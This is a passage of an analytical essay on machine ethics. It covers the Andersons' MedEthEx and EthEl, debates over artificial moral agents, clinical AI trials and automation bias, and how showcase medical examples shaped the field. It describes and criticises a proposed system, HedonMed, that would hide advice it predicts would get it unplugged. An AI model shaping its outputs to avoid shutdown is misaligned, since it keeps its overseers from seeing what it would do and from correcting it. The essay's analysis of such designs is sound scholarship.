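The Andersons' case for eldercare robots makes it harder to assume that someone will be available. In the 2019 reply, they cite a shortage of people to do the work. Their example is a robot for someone who wants to stay at home "when no trained human being is available". Such a robot can still send an email, but the person who reads it may be an hour's drive away. A relative watching over the internet, as in the 2008 video, could see a fall but couldn't help the person up.

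A care home at least has someone on duty. In an invented example, one nurse looks after 40 residents from 22:00 to 6:00, and each resident has a reminder robot. If the robots send an average of one alert per resident per night, and each alert takes ten minutes to deal with, the alerts will take up 400 of the nurse's 480 minutes.

The alerts will also tend to arrive together, because many residents take their tablets at bedtime. Suppose twelve arrive at midnight, and the nurse reaches the seventh resident at 1:00 and the twelfth at 1:50. In the earlier example of the Parkinson's tablet, EthEl notified the overseer an hour before the harm reached its maximum. If all twelve residents had missed a drug of that kind, the last six would have suffered the full harm by the time the nurse arrived, even though every robot had sent its alert on time.

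Each robot has followed its principle. EthEl counts an alert against the patient's autonomy, but it has no score for the delay the alert causes to other residents. That would be a matter of justice, the medical principle that the Andersons left out of MedEthEx. Their method might help, since a computer could use duty scores to decide which alert the nurse should answer first. Ethicists would first have to judge cases in which two residents need the nurse at the same time, and the robots would have to share their information.

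Even a late alert may be better than none, because without the robots the nurse might not learn about a missed dose until morning. This advantage is smaller if she used to look in on everyone at midnight and now stays at the desk to answer alerts. A robot that has lost its connection sends no alerts, so its resident appears fine from the desk.

### Should machines make moral decisions at all?

In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) would leave moral decisions to people. They use "artificial moral agent" to mean a robot that reasons about what is right without direct human input at the time, and whose reasoning goes beyond safety. They examine the reasons machine ethicists give for building such robots and find none adequate.

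They distinguish between being in a morally charged situation and having a moral role. A therapy dog in a care home could hurt someone, so people train it to be safe and reliable, but nobody asks it to reason about ethics. Their main example from AI is Corti, a system that analyses emergency calls for signs of a heart attack. Lives depend on its accuracy, but it only informs the operator, who makes the decision and is responsible for it.

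On this view, the way to prevent harm is to make machines safe or to restrict where people use them. Lawn mowers have guards, and people don't use chainsaws in nurseries. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also doubt that designers know what a good robot would do. If an old man asks his robot for a fourth glass of wine, fetching it might respect his wishes or worsen his health. They add that people who leave moral decisions to machines may lose the skill of making those decisions themselves. They call for a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills, but would still let academics study the subject.

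Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, reply that safety is not enough, and they use EthEl to show why. A robot designed only for safety might try to make sure a patient always takes his medication, even when he has chosen not to. To treat him properly, it has to weigh the possible harm against his autonomy. They add that safety also falls short when a robot could do harm by failing to act, for example by not helping someone who has fallen into a river, and when it has to choose between two people's safety.

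Formosa and Ryan conclude that a machine should make moral judgements only where handing the decision to a person would be impossible, too slow or inefficient, or otherwise unnecessary or inappropriate. Their main example is a self-driving car that has to brake in an emergency, when there is no time to consult anyone. They think a toaster shouldn't make such judgements, and that people may want to stay in control of weapons.

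They are right that a care robot must consider more than safety, but their own condition is harder to apply to EthEl. A car may have less than a second to decide, whereas the full harm from a late Parkinson's tablet took five hours to occur. If nobody can decide in that time, the cause is a lack of staff. A care home might reasonably decide that calling a nurse about every late tablet would be too inefficient, but then the case for the robot's moral judgement depends on how many nurses the home employs.

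Van Wynsberghe and Robbins could also reply that people can do the weighing in advance. A doctor and a patient might agree that the robot should remind him twice and then leave him alone. The robot would follow that instruction without representing autonomy, as an implicit ethical agent in Moor's sense. Alejandro Rosas, who also co-wrote the 2019 reply, likewise thinks that programmers can give today's healthcare robots all the ethics they need through implicit rules. An explicit principle is more useful in situations that the doctor and patient did not discuss, but those are also the situations in which a human supervisor will find the robot's behaviour hardest to foresee.

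Neither side in this exchange pays much attention to how the human decides. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins consider Corti acceptable because the operator remains in charge, and Formosa and Ryan agree that such a system makes no moral decision of its own. But an operator who always follows Corti is in charge only formally, and one who always ignores it gets no benefit from it. Recent medical studies provide evidence of both problems.

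### Alerts in Kenyan clinics

Most tests of medical language models have used exam questions or simulated patients. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery*, Sautmann and Schwartz (2026) note that fewer studies have used real patient information or realistic clinical settings. One of the largest of these took place at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship.

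*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied AI Consult, a tool that uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check a clinician's notes during a visit. It shows a green tick if it finds no problem, a yellow bell for a moderate concern, and a red pop-up for a serious one. The clinician must acknowledge a red alert but may then carry on without changing anything. This is close to MedEthEx's arrangement, except that AI Consult comments without being asked.

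Penda randomly gave half the clinicians in each of 15 clinics access to AI Consult. The study covered 39,849 visits, and 108 physicians rated the records of 5,666 of those visits without knowing which clinicians had used the tool. In the main period, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it.

Displaying the alerts wasn't enough to produce this result. During the first month, treatment errors fell by only about 4%, which could have been chance. The software also ran silently for the clinicians without access, so the researchers could compare how often each group finished a visit with a red warning still in place. At the start, the rate was 35–40% in both groups, so clinicians who could see the warnings were resolving few more problems than those who couldn't.

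Penda then made the tool faster and more reliable, appointed colleagues to promote it, and coached clinicians individually. It also told each clinician how their rate of unresolved red alerts compared with their colleagues'. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% in the other group. So even a supervisor who is present and informed may need considerable support before she acts on a warning.

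An infant who died during the first month had come in with vomiting, fever and low oxygen. AI Consult produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. Korom and colleagues could not establish whether the clinician saw them, because the tool did not yet reliably show red alerts or record who had acknowledged them.

But a clinician who leaves an alert red isn't always wrong. The physicians' ratings show how often they found an error, depending on the tool's final colour:

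| Final colour | Visits with a diagnostic error | Visits with a treatment error |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 46% | 68% |
| Yellow | 35% | 54% |
| Green | 21% | 34% |

The colours are informative, but the physicians found no treatment error in about a third of the visits that ended in red, and did find one in about a third of those that ended in green. Two physicians who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error, so these figures are rough. Even so, a clinician who treated green as a guarantee would miss many errors.

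One clinician complained of red alerts for prescribing injections, even after recording that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep anything down, including medicine. Ignoring those alerts was presumably right, but it would have counted against the clinician in Penda's comparison. The coaching made people more responsive to warnings, which is good if the warnings are mostly right, but it also gave them less reason to practise overruling the tool.

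Supervision also took time. The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with AI Consult and 13.0 without it. The extra three minutes may be worthwhile in a clinic, but the nurse with 40 residents doesn't have time for them.

OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis, and several of its employees were authors. The researchers found no case in which the tool's advice had actively caused harm, but they had only 12 safety reports to go on. Eight days after their visit, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, against 4.3% of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. About 60% of patients did not answer the follow-up call.

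A later trial at Penda measured patient outcomes more directly. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026) reports that 103 clinical officers were randomly assigned to work with or without the tool, and that 9,691 patients were enrolled between April and July 2025. Experts judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days. According to ReachMD, a medical education site, treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of those whose clinicians did not, which is not a significant difference. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* reports that the tool was safe and improved the quality of clinical decisions.

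These results are compatible. Treatment failed for only about 100 patients in each group, so the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit or harm. Michigan Public (2026) interviewed a clinician, Njeri, who credits the tool with catching a child's condition she would otherwise have missed. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis, and the child may need surgery. Her account shows how a warning can help a supervisor who acts on it, but not how often one does.

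### When the advice is wrong

Penda's first problem was that clinicians ignored good advice. Other researchers have studied automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when there is good reason to doubt it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of the suggestions wrong. Inexperienced radiologists classified about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82% to about 45%.

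In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested whether training protects doctors from wrong AI advice. All 44 doctors in the study, which took place in Pakistan, had taken a 20-hour course on using AI that taught them to evaluate its answers critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers had put errors into the advice on three of the cases. These doctors scored about 73% for diagnostic accuracy, compared with 85% for those who received correct advice.

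Both experiments show that a doctor's presence is not enough to stop bad advice. But we can't use them to estimate how many patients automation bias harms, because they contained far more errors than a good system would make. Rare errors might be even harder to catch, because a doctor who has seen a hundred good suggestions has less reason to check the next one.

MedEthEx could have a similar effect, although no one seems to have tested it. A nurse who is unsure whether a patient's fear is irrational might enter a guess, then receive firm advice with a principle and a precedent. The justification would be valid for the case as she described it, but it might make her too confident in her guess. One remedy would be to ask her what she would do before showing her the answer. The program could then flag any difference between the two, and she would have to decide whether her judgement or her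 description of the patient was wrong.

### Patients on their own

The Andersons built MedEthEx for health workers, but people who consult a chatbot about their symptoms usually have no medical training, and no clinician reads the conversation. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical situations and asked them what might be wrong and where to seek help. Some used one of three language models, and the others used whatever they would normally use at home.

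When the researchers gave the models the full descriptions, the models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People using the same models did so in less than 35% of cases, and were no better than the control group at choosing where to go for help. They often left out important details or failed to pick the right suggestion from several. Today's models are much better and may ask more useful questions. But the study is a reason not to count the user as a safeguard, because people using the models did much worse than the models alone.

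Prescription renewals raise the question of when a clinician can safely stop supervising the machine. In January 2026, Utah announced a trial in which an AI system from Doctronic would renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs, excluding some riskier kinds such as painkillers that can be abused. Under the announced terms, doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, after which the system could renew drugs in that class without a doctor approving each renewal. Here society, through a state government, decides where a machine may act and makes its permission depend on a period of supervision.

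That arrangement is more careful than assuming that a doctor will always be watching, and a review of 250 renewals would probably expose a common fault. If the system made a dangerous mistake in one renewal out of 100, the chance that the doctors would see no example of it would be about 8% (0.99²⁵⁰). If it made one in 1,000, the chance would be about 78% (0.999²⁵⁰). Both figures assume that the mistakes occur at random and that the doctors recognise every one they see, though the studies of automation bias give some reason to doubt that doctors would.

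Pharmacists, patients or continued monitoring would therefore have to catch rare mistakes later. But a patient whose renewals have gone smoothly may have stopped seeing the doctor who would have noticed that the drug no longer suited her.

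## Whether the choice of cases produced the assumptions

Machine ethics may have assumed human supervision because it started with medicine and eldercare, where doctors, nurses and other health workers are usually somewhere near the patient. It may have picked up its assumptions of fixed capability and the closed action list in the same way. If so, a different showcase machine would have led the field to different assumptions. This explanation would be wrong if researchers who chose other machines made the same assumptions anyway, or if researchers who kept the medical examples dropped them.

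The assumptions may instead have come from the method, because a technique that learns a rule from solved cases needs a finished rule and a fixed set of answers, whatever the subject. They may also have come from the technology of the time. Robots could do very little in 2005, and no program could read a patient's own account of why he refused a tablet, so designers may have had no choice.

These explanations predict different things:

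- If the examples were responsible, the assumptions should change when researchers apply the same method to a different machine.
- If the method was responsible, they should change when researchers apply a different method to the same machine.
- If the technology was responsible, they should fade as machines improve, in every domain.

On balance, the evidence supports the causal claim moderately well for human supervision and poorly for the other two assumptions.

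### How medical was the field?

The causal claim depends on medicine and eldercare having been prominent. Neither is mentioned in any of the nineteen titles that AAAI lists for the 2005 symposium, or in any of the 31 chapter titles in the collection that Anderson and Anderson edited in 2011. Titles are a crude guide, however. *A Prima Facie Duty Approach to Machine Ethics*, the editors' own chapter (Anderson and Anderson, 2011), cites both MedEthEx and EthEl, though neither appears in its title.

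Medicine was more prominent among the systems people had built, because there were so few of them. In *Artificial Moral Agents (AMAs)*, the ethicist Wendell Wallach (2007) recalled that only three presentations at the 2005 symposium related to implementations, and that these were "pretty primitive". He went on to describe the medical adviser MedEthEx as "quite a lovely, little logical system" that worked in "a very confined ethical universe". At least one of the field's leading writers, then, admired the showcase system without treating it as representative of ethical machines in general.

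Later surveys found more systems. For *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) searched eight databases, followed up the authors' other work, and found 49 papers describing 48 ethical machines. In *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, Nallur (2020) complains that the attempts he reviewed were concentrated in very few domains. He points out that people expect different ethical behaviour from a car than from a healthcare robot, and notes that nobody tested MedEthEx with users in a real setting.

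A survey of implementations can't be used to count the people who began thinking about ethical machines from some other starting point, because it will mostly miss researchers who start from a machine that nobody can build yet. Tolmeijer and colleagues accepted only papers that described a system in enough detail to build it, and they left out "Friendly AI" as a search term because it covers theoretical work. They credit the term to Yampolskiy, although Eliezer Yudkowsky had used it in the title of *Creating Friendly AI* in 2001.

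### The Andersons' car

The driving example that the Andersons worked out with GenEth is the most direct test of the causal claim, because the machine changed while the researchers and the method stayed the same.

The list of options stayed closed when the case changed. The car can either take control or leave the driver in control, although a real car could also sound a warning or slow down gently. The technology of the time doesn't explain this restriction, because Anderson and Anderson describe the capabilities their car would need as "just beyond current technology" and so could have imagined a car with more options.

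Fixed capability survived as well. GenEth learned a rule from six cases, and nothing the car met on the road would alter it. In words, the rule prefers whichever option does better on any one of these:

- staying in lane;
- preventing a collision;
- preventing imminent harm to people;
- keeping to the speed limit, provided the option is not much worse at preventing harm.

A fifth clause protects the driver's autonomy when nothing much else is at stake.

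Suppose a driver is going slightly too fast and there is no emergency. In the Andersons' scoring of ordinary speeding, taking control rates 2 higher than not taking control on the speed limit and 2 lower on autonomy. The speed clause sets no minimum for autonomy, so the car takes over. Under GenEth's rule for medication reminders, any harm was likewise enough to justify notifying the overseer. In both domains, the program left autonomy out of a clause because no training case required including it. Speeding and missed tablets have little else in common, so the resemblance comes from the learning method.

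The human role did change in the driving cases. In one, somebody is standing in front of the car, the driver has not begun to brake, and there is hardly any time left. The right answer is for the car to overrule the driver and take control. EthEl, the eldercare robot, would notify a person at this point, and it has an overseer who can overrule it. Here the only person available is the driver, who is the one making the mistake.

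A weakness of this comparison is that the Andersons had spent about ten years on medical examples before they turned to cars, and they may have brought their habits with them. If so, the closed list and fixed capability could have come from medicine and stayed in the method when they applied it to cars. Checking this requires systems built by other people.

### Other people's care robots and clinical advisers

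If eldercare itself led designers to these assumptions, later researchers who took up eldercare should have made them too. Some did not.

Lucas and Comstock begin with EthEl's own dilemma and propose a utilitarian successor named HedonMed. At first it would give much the same answers as EthEl, but as it gathered information and experts revised its values, its decisions might come to contradict the duties EthEl follows. Lucas and Comstock keep the same patient, medicine and four actions, and drop just the assumption that the system's capability is fixed. HedonMed is only a design, and they say it needs technology that did not exist.

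They expect doctors to abandon a machine whose advice few of them can accept, and they want HedonMed to take this into account. If it foresaw that a decision would seem so inhumane that everyone would agree to "pull its plug", it would have a decisive reason not to give that answer. They treat this as a safeguard, but doctors would then see only the advice that the machine expected them to tolerate, and could no longer tell from its answers what it would do if nobody could unplug it. An example that began as a medication reminder now involves something close to the self-preserving machine that Omohundro described.

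Misselhorn also drops the assumption of fixed capability, though her case is still eldercare. Her robot would first ask its user to choose between options in a series of scenarios, and build a profile of how much the user values things such as health, privacy and independence. It would then keep adjusting the profile as the user rated its decisions. It would also monitor itself and switch itself off if it found a serious safety problem.

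Misselhorn lets the example shape her assumptions, but this does much less harm because she does it openly and says where the assumptions stop applying. Her design is for people who live at home and can still make their own decisions, and she excludes care homes. She also warns against copying the design in self-driving cars, because a car affects many people besides its owner.

METHAD is evidence for the opposite view. It is a clinical adviser with no if-then rules. Meier, Hein and colleagues explain in *METHAD* that a genetic algorithm starts with random guesses about how strongly each fact should count, keeps the guesses that best match the ethicists' answers, and creates new ones from them. This method is very different from the Andersons', but the assumptions are nearly the same. People train the system before anyone uses it, a score of 0.5 or higher counts as approval of a treatment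 and a lower score as rejection, and staff make the decision.

Meier and colleagues attribute the two answers to their training method, so this supports the causal claim less than it appears to. The method requires a definite label for every case, so someone had to record whether ethicists endorsed or rejected the treatment. On supervision, however, they do appeal to the domain. They think most people would more readily accept moral decisions from a self-driving car than from a machine in a clinic.

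A more recent paper by Respess, Blalock and Lobaton, *The Promises and Challenges for Ethical Carebots*, describes Sava, a humanoid Pepper robot meant for people with mild cognitive impairment. In a pilot study, eleven older adults and nine family carers cared most about compatibility and the quality of social interaction. The ethical part is still a proposal, in which Sava would judge a situation by a person's character, the action and its likely consequences, so that it could distinguish an intruder from a neighbour who has heard a fall. It would also have to decide when to dispense medication to a patient who hasn't asked for it, a dilemma similar to the one EthEl's designers faced.

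A conversational robot that uses a language model no longer has a closed list of things to say. Better technology is the obvious explanation for this difference from EthEl, since both work in eldercare. But Respess and colleagues still call for constant evaluation by human partners, so supervision has so far lasted longer in eldercare than the closed list has.

Healthcare can also support opposite conclusions about how adaptable a machine should be. In his part of the reply by Poulsen and colleagues, Adam Poulsen argues that moral machines belong in healthcare because good care has to be adapted to each person, but he would limit them to predetermined scenarios.

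### Engineering, war and Asimov's laws

Engineering cases led to even stronger human control than medical cases did. The computer scientist Bruce McLaren wrote two programs that work with ethical cases. Truth-Teller compares two scenarios and highlights the differences. SIROCCO takes a case, for example one from industrial engineering, and searches a database for others with similar elements. Wallach notes that neither program makes a recommendation, so the user must make the whole judgement. Anderson and Anderson describe McLaren and some other contributors to the 2011 collection as uncomfortable with letting machines make ethical decisions.

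The closed list doesn't depend on if-then rules either, since Marcello Guarini's neural network had one without them. The network learned from examples to classify actions as acceptable or unacceptable, so it had two possible answers, like MedEthEx. Any system that learns from solved cases needs a fixed set of answers that people can use to label those cases. The method explanation is therefore stronger if it attributes the closed list to learning from solved cases rather than to rules.

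The way researchers test their systems has a similar effect. Nallur observes that researchers tend to test implementations on ethical dilemmas. A typical dilemma offers two bad options, so a machine needs only two actions to be tested on it.

The wish for guarantees can also lead designers to restrict a machine. One team used a mathematical technique called model checking to verify that an autonomous aircraft would pick the plan that raised the fewest ethical concerns. Nallur objects that the proof assumes a single context that the designers have foreseen.

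In 2005, though, some researchers were already imagining less restricted systems. The web-based "safety valve" that Rzepka and Araki proposed could in principle produce judgments about anything people write about, and those judgments would change as people wrote new things. It was only an idea, but it shows that researchers could think beyond a closed list even with the tools of the time.

The roboticist Ronald Arkin chose war as his case. His design for military robots includes an "ethical governor", which checks the robot's planned actions against constraints drawn from the laws of war, and an "ethical adaptor", which turns unethical actions into ethical ones. Because the governor rules actions out, nobody has to list the permitted ones in advance. But it needs constraints that a computer can check, and according to Nallur, no known governor could determine whether a use of force is proportionate.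 People would still decide whether to go to war, but Arkin says that such a weapon could behave satisfactorily in many conditions "without requiring explicit direction from the human".

Dieter Vanderelst and Alan Winfield programmed Asimov's three laws of robotics into a Nao, the same model of robot that the Andersons used. Every few seconds, the program's consequence engine predicts what the robot's planned action will lead to. It penalises outcomes that break a law, with the heaviest penalty for harm to a human. If a violation seems likely, it interrupts the plan and creates new goals. The closed list is much less restrictive than in the Andersons' Nao, so the limits of the hardware can't fully explain the restrictions on theirs. Nallur warns that, with this approach, a small typing error in the code could completely reverse the robot's priorities.

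The table compares these systems. Several of them exist only as designs.

| System | Domain | Learns after release? | Actions or answers | Human role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedEthEx | Medicine | No | Two | Health worker can ignore the advice |
| METHAD | Medicine | No | For or against one treatment | Staff decide |
| EthEl | Eldercare | No | Remind or not, notify or not | Overseer enters settings and receives alerts |
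| HedonMed (design) | Eldercare | Yes | Same as EthEl | Experts revise its values and can unplug it |
| Misselhorn's robot (design) | Eldercare at home | Yes | More or less insistent interventions | User rates its decisions |
| Sava (ethics still a proposal) | Eldercare | Not specified | Open-ended conversation | People evaluate it constantly |
| GenEth's car (design) | Driving | No | Two | Car can overrule the driver |
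| SIROCCO | Engineering | Not specified | Finds similar cases, recommends nothing | User makes the whole judgement |
| Guarini's network | General moral cases | No | Two labels | People supply the training answers |
| Arkin's robot (design) | War | Possibly, through its adaptor | Whatever it plans, unless the governor forbids it | People decide on war, but need not direct every action |
| Vanderelst and Winfield's Nao | Laboratory | No | Can create new goals | People set the penalties beforehand |

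Only two systems clearly keep learning after release, and both are for eldercare, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the choice of cases had produced the assumptions. The closed list appears in medicine, eldercare, driving and Guarini's general cases, usually in systems that people trained on solved cases. It is loosest in systems whose designers used a language model, a governor or a prediction of consequences.

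Human supervision varies more with the domain. A person remains close to the decision in all six medical and eldercare systems, but can be absent from it in the car and the military robot. How quickly a decision must be made probably matters more than whether it is medical, because people also have hours or days to think in engineering ethics. These eleven systems are too few, and too deliberately chosen, to prove any of this, but they fit the causal claim for supervision much better than for the other two assumptions.

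### Writers who started with a different machine

J. Storrs Hall's essay *Ethics for Machines* (2000) appeared four years before the Andersons' first paper on machine ethics. Hall counts as a machine any set of rules that determines behaviour. His main example is the United States government, where officials recognise the facts of a case and the rules determine what happens next. He expected future machines to be similar, in that their behaviour would result from decisions by many people, and eventually by other machines, in ways nobody could fully foresee.

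None of the three assumptions holds for Hall's machines. He expected computers to become as intelligent as people and then far more intelligent, making "us" the lower-order creatures. He thought it unwise just to instruct them to favour humans, because machines smarter than us would find the loopholes. They would need a sound ethics that was as valuable to them as to us. Hall was optimistic that they would see the point of having a conscience and thank us for it. That is a lot to rely on, and he gives little reason to expect it beyond the benefits of cooperation.

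Yudkowsky, Bill Hibbard and, later, Muehlhauser and Helm also started from an AI that can improve itself. Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* is about the goals of such an AI. In *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines*, which the 2005 symposium turned down, Hibbard expected machines more intelligent than people to take over the design of their successors. He proposed building ethics into the rewards from which the machines learn.

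These writers chose a different machine and made different assumptions, which fits the causal claim, but their assumptions could easily have shaped their choice of machine instead. Hall extrapolated from fifty years of growth in computing power, concluded that machines would outgrow us, and so wrote about machines that do. The Andersons wanted to persuade doubters with something that worked, so they limited their scope. In each case, the example and the assumptions may both have come from how soon the writers expected powerful machines and whether they wanted to build something in the meantime.

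*Moral Machines* (2009), by Wallach and the philosopher Colin Allen, is an intermediate case. It rates machines on two scales, autonomy and sensitivity to ethical considerations. Misselhorn explains that a hammer is at the bottom of both, an autopilot has a good deal of autonomy but little or no ethical sensitivity, and MedEthEx has a good deal of ethical sensitivity but little or no autonomy. Because the scales leave room for many other kinds of machine, readers are unlikely to mistake MedEthEx for the whole subject.

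Yet starting from rising autonomy did not free Wallach and Allen from the field's assumptions. Shulman and colleagues list four assumptions that they find in machine ethics:

- people design the machines, and the machines cannot alter their own architecture;
- people will be more powerful than the machines, and so can give them reasons to cooperate;
- people can test the machines in surroundings much like those in which they will work;
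- development will be gradual, with plenty of opportunity for human supervision.

They cite a European roadmap for robot ethics for the first, nobody for the second, and an article by Wallach, Allen and Iva Smit for the last two. Supervision here means overseeing how machines develop over the years, which is broader than having a nurse answer an alert, but it still assumes that people will be able to intervene.

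No critic or historian seems to have argued directly that the medical examples produced the assumptions. Shulman and colleagues come closest, but they attribute the assumptions to the field's motivation, which they say came from "planned next-generation robotic systems" for which the assumptions were reasonable. This is a version of the technology explanation, but about the robots people expected to have soon. It also explains why researchers with no interest in medicine assumed much the same things as the Andersons.

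### Self-improving machines in the Andersons' own book

The showcase systems may also have led the field to neglect machines whose abilities grow, and the early evidence suggests some neglect. In *Rebuttal to Reviews for 2005 AAAI Symposium on Machine Ethics*, Hibbard says that the organisers offered him a poster and a short abstract in place of his paper, and that they rejected a paper by a well-known writer on AI ethics on how intelligent machines would affect society. This is only his account, and he blames poor reviewing, not an interest in medicine.

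By 2011 the subject had a place in the field's main collection. The editors, Anderson and Anderson, included two chapters by Hall, "Ethics for Machines" and "Ethics for Self-Improving Machines". In their introduction, they report his view that computers will "ultimately be able to do anything a human can" and might become more intelligent than we are.

However, the Andersons' own chapter in the book, on learning principles from ethicists, is in the part about approaches to building ethical machines, while Hall's chapter on self-improvement is in the final part, among the visions of the future. The field discussed growing capability, but apparently as a matter for later, separate from the machines it was then designing.

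In the same introduction, the Andersons contrast the eldercare robot with a cash machine, whose possible actions designers can anticipate. They say the robot will have to weigh ethical factors in situations that designers can't all foresee. But they also repeat Susan Anderson's view that people create machines to "function in specific, limited domains", and that an ethical theory for machines therefore need not be complete. That description fits a robot that reminds people to take their tablets, but not the machines in Hall's chapters.
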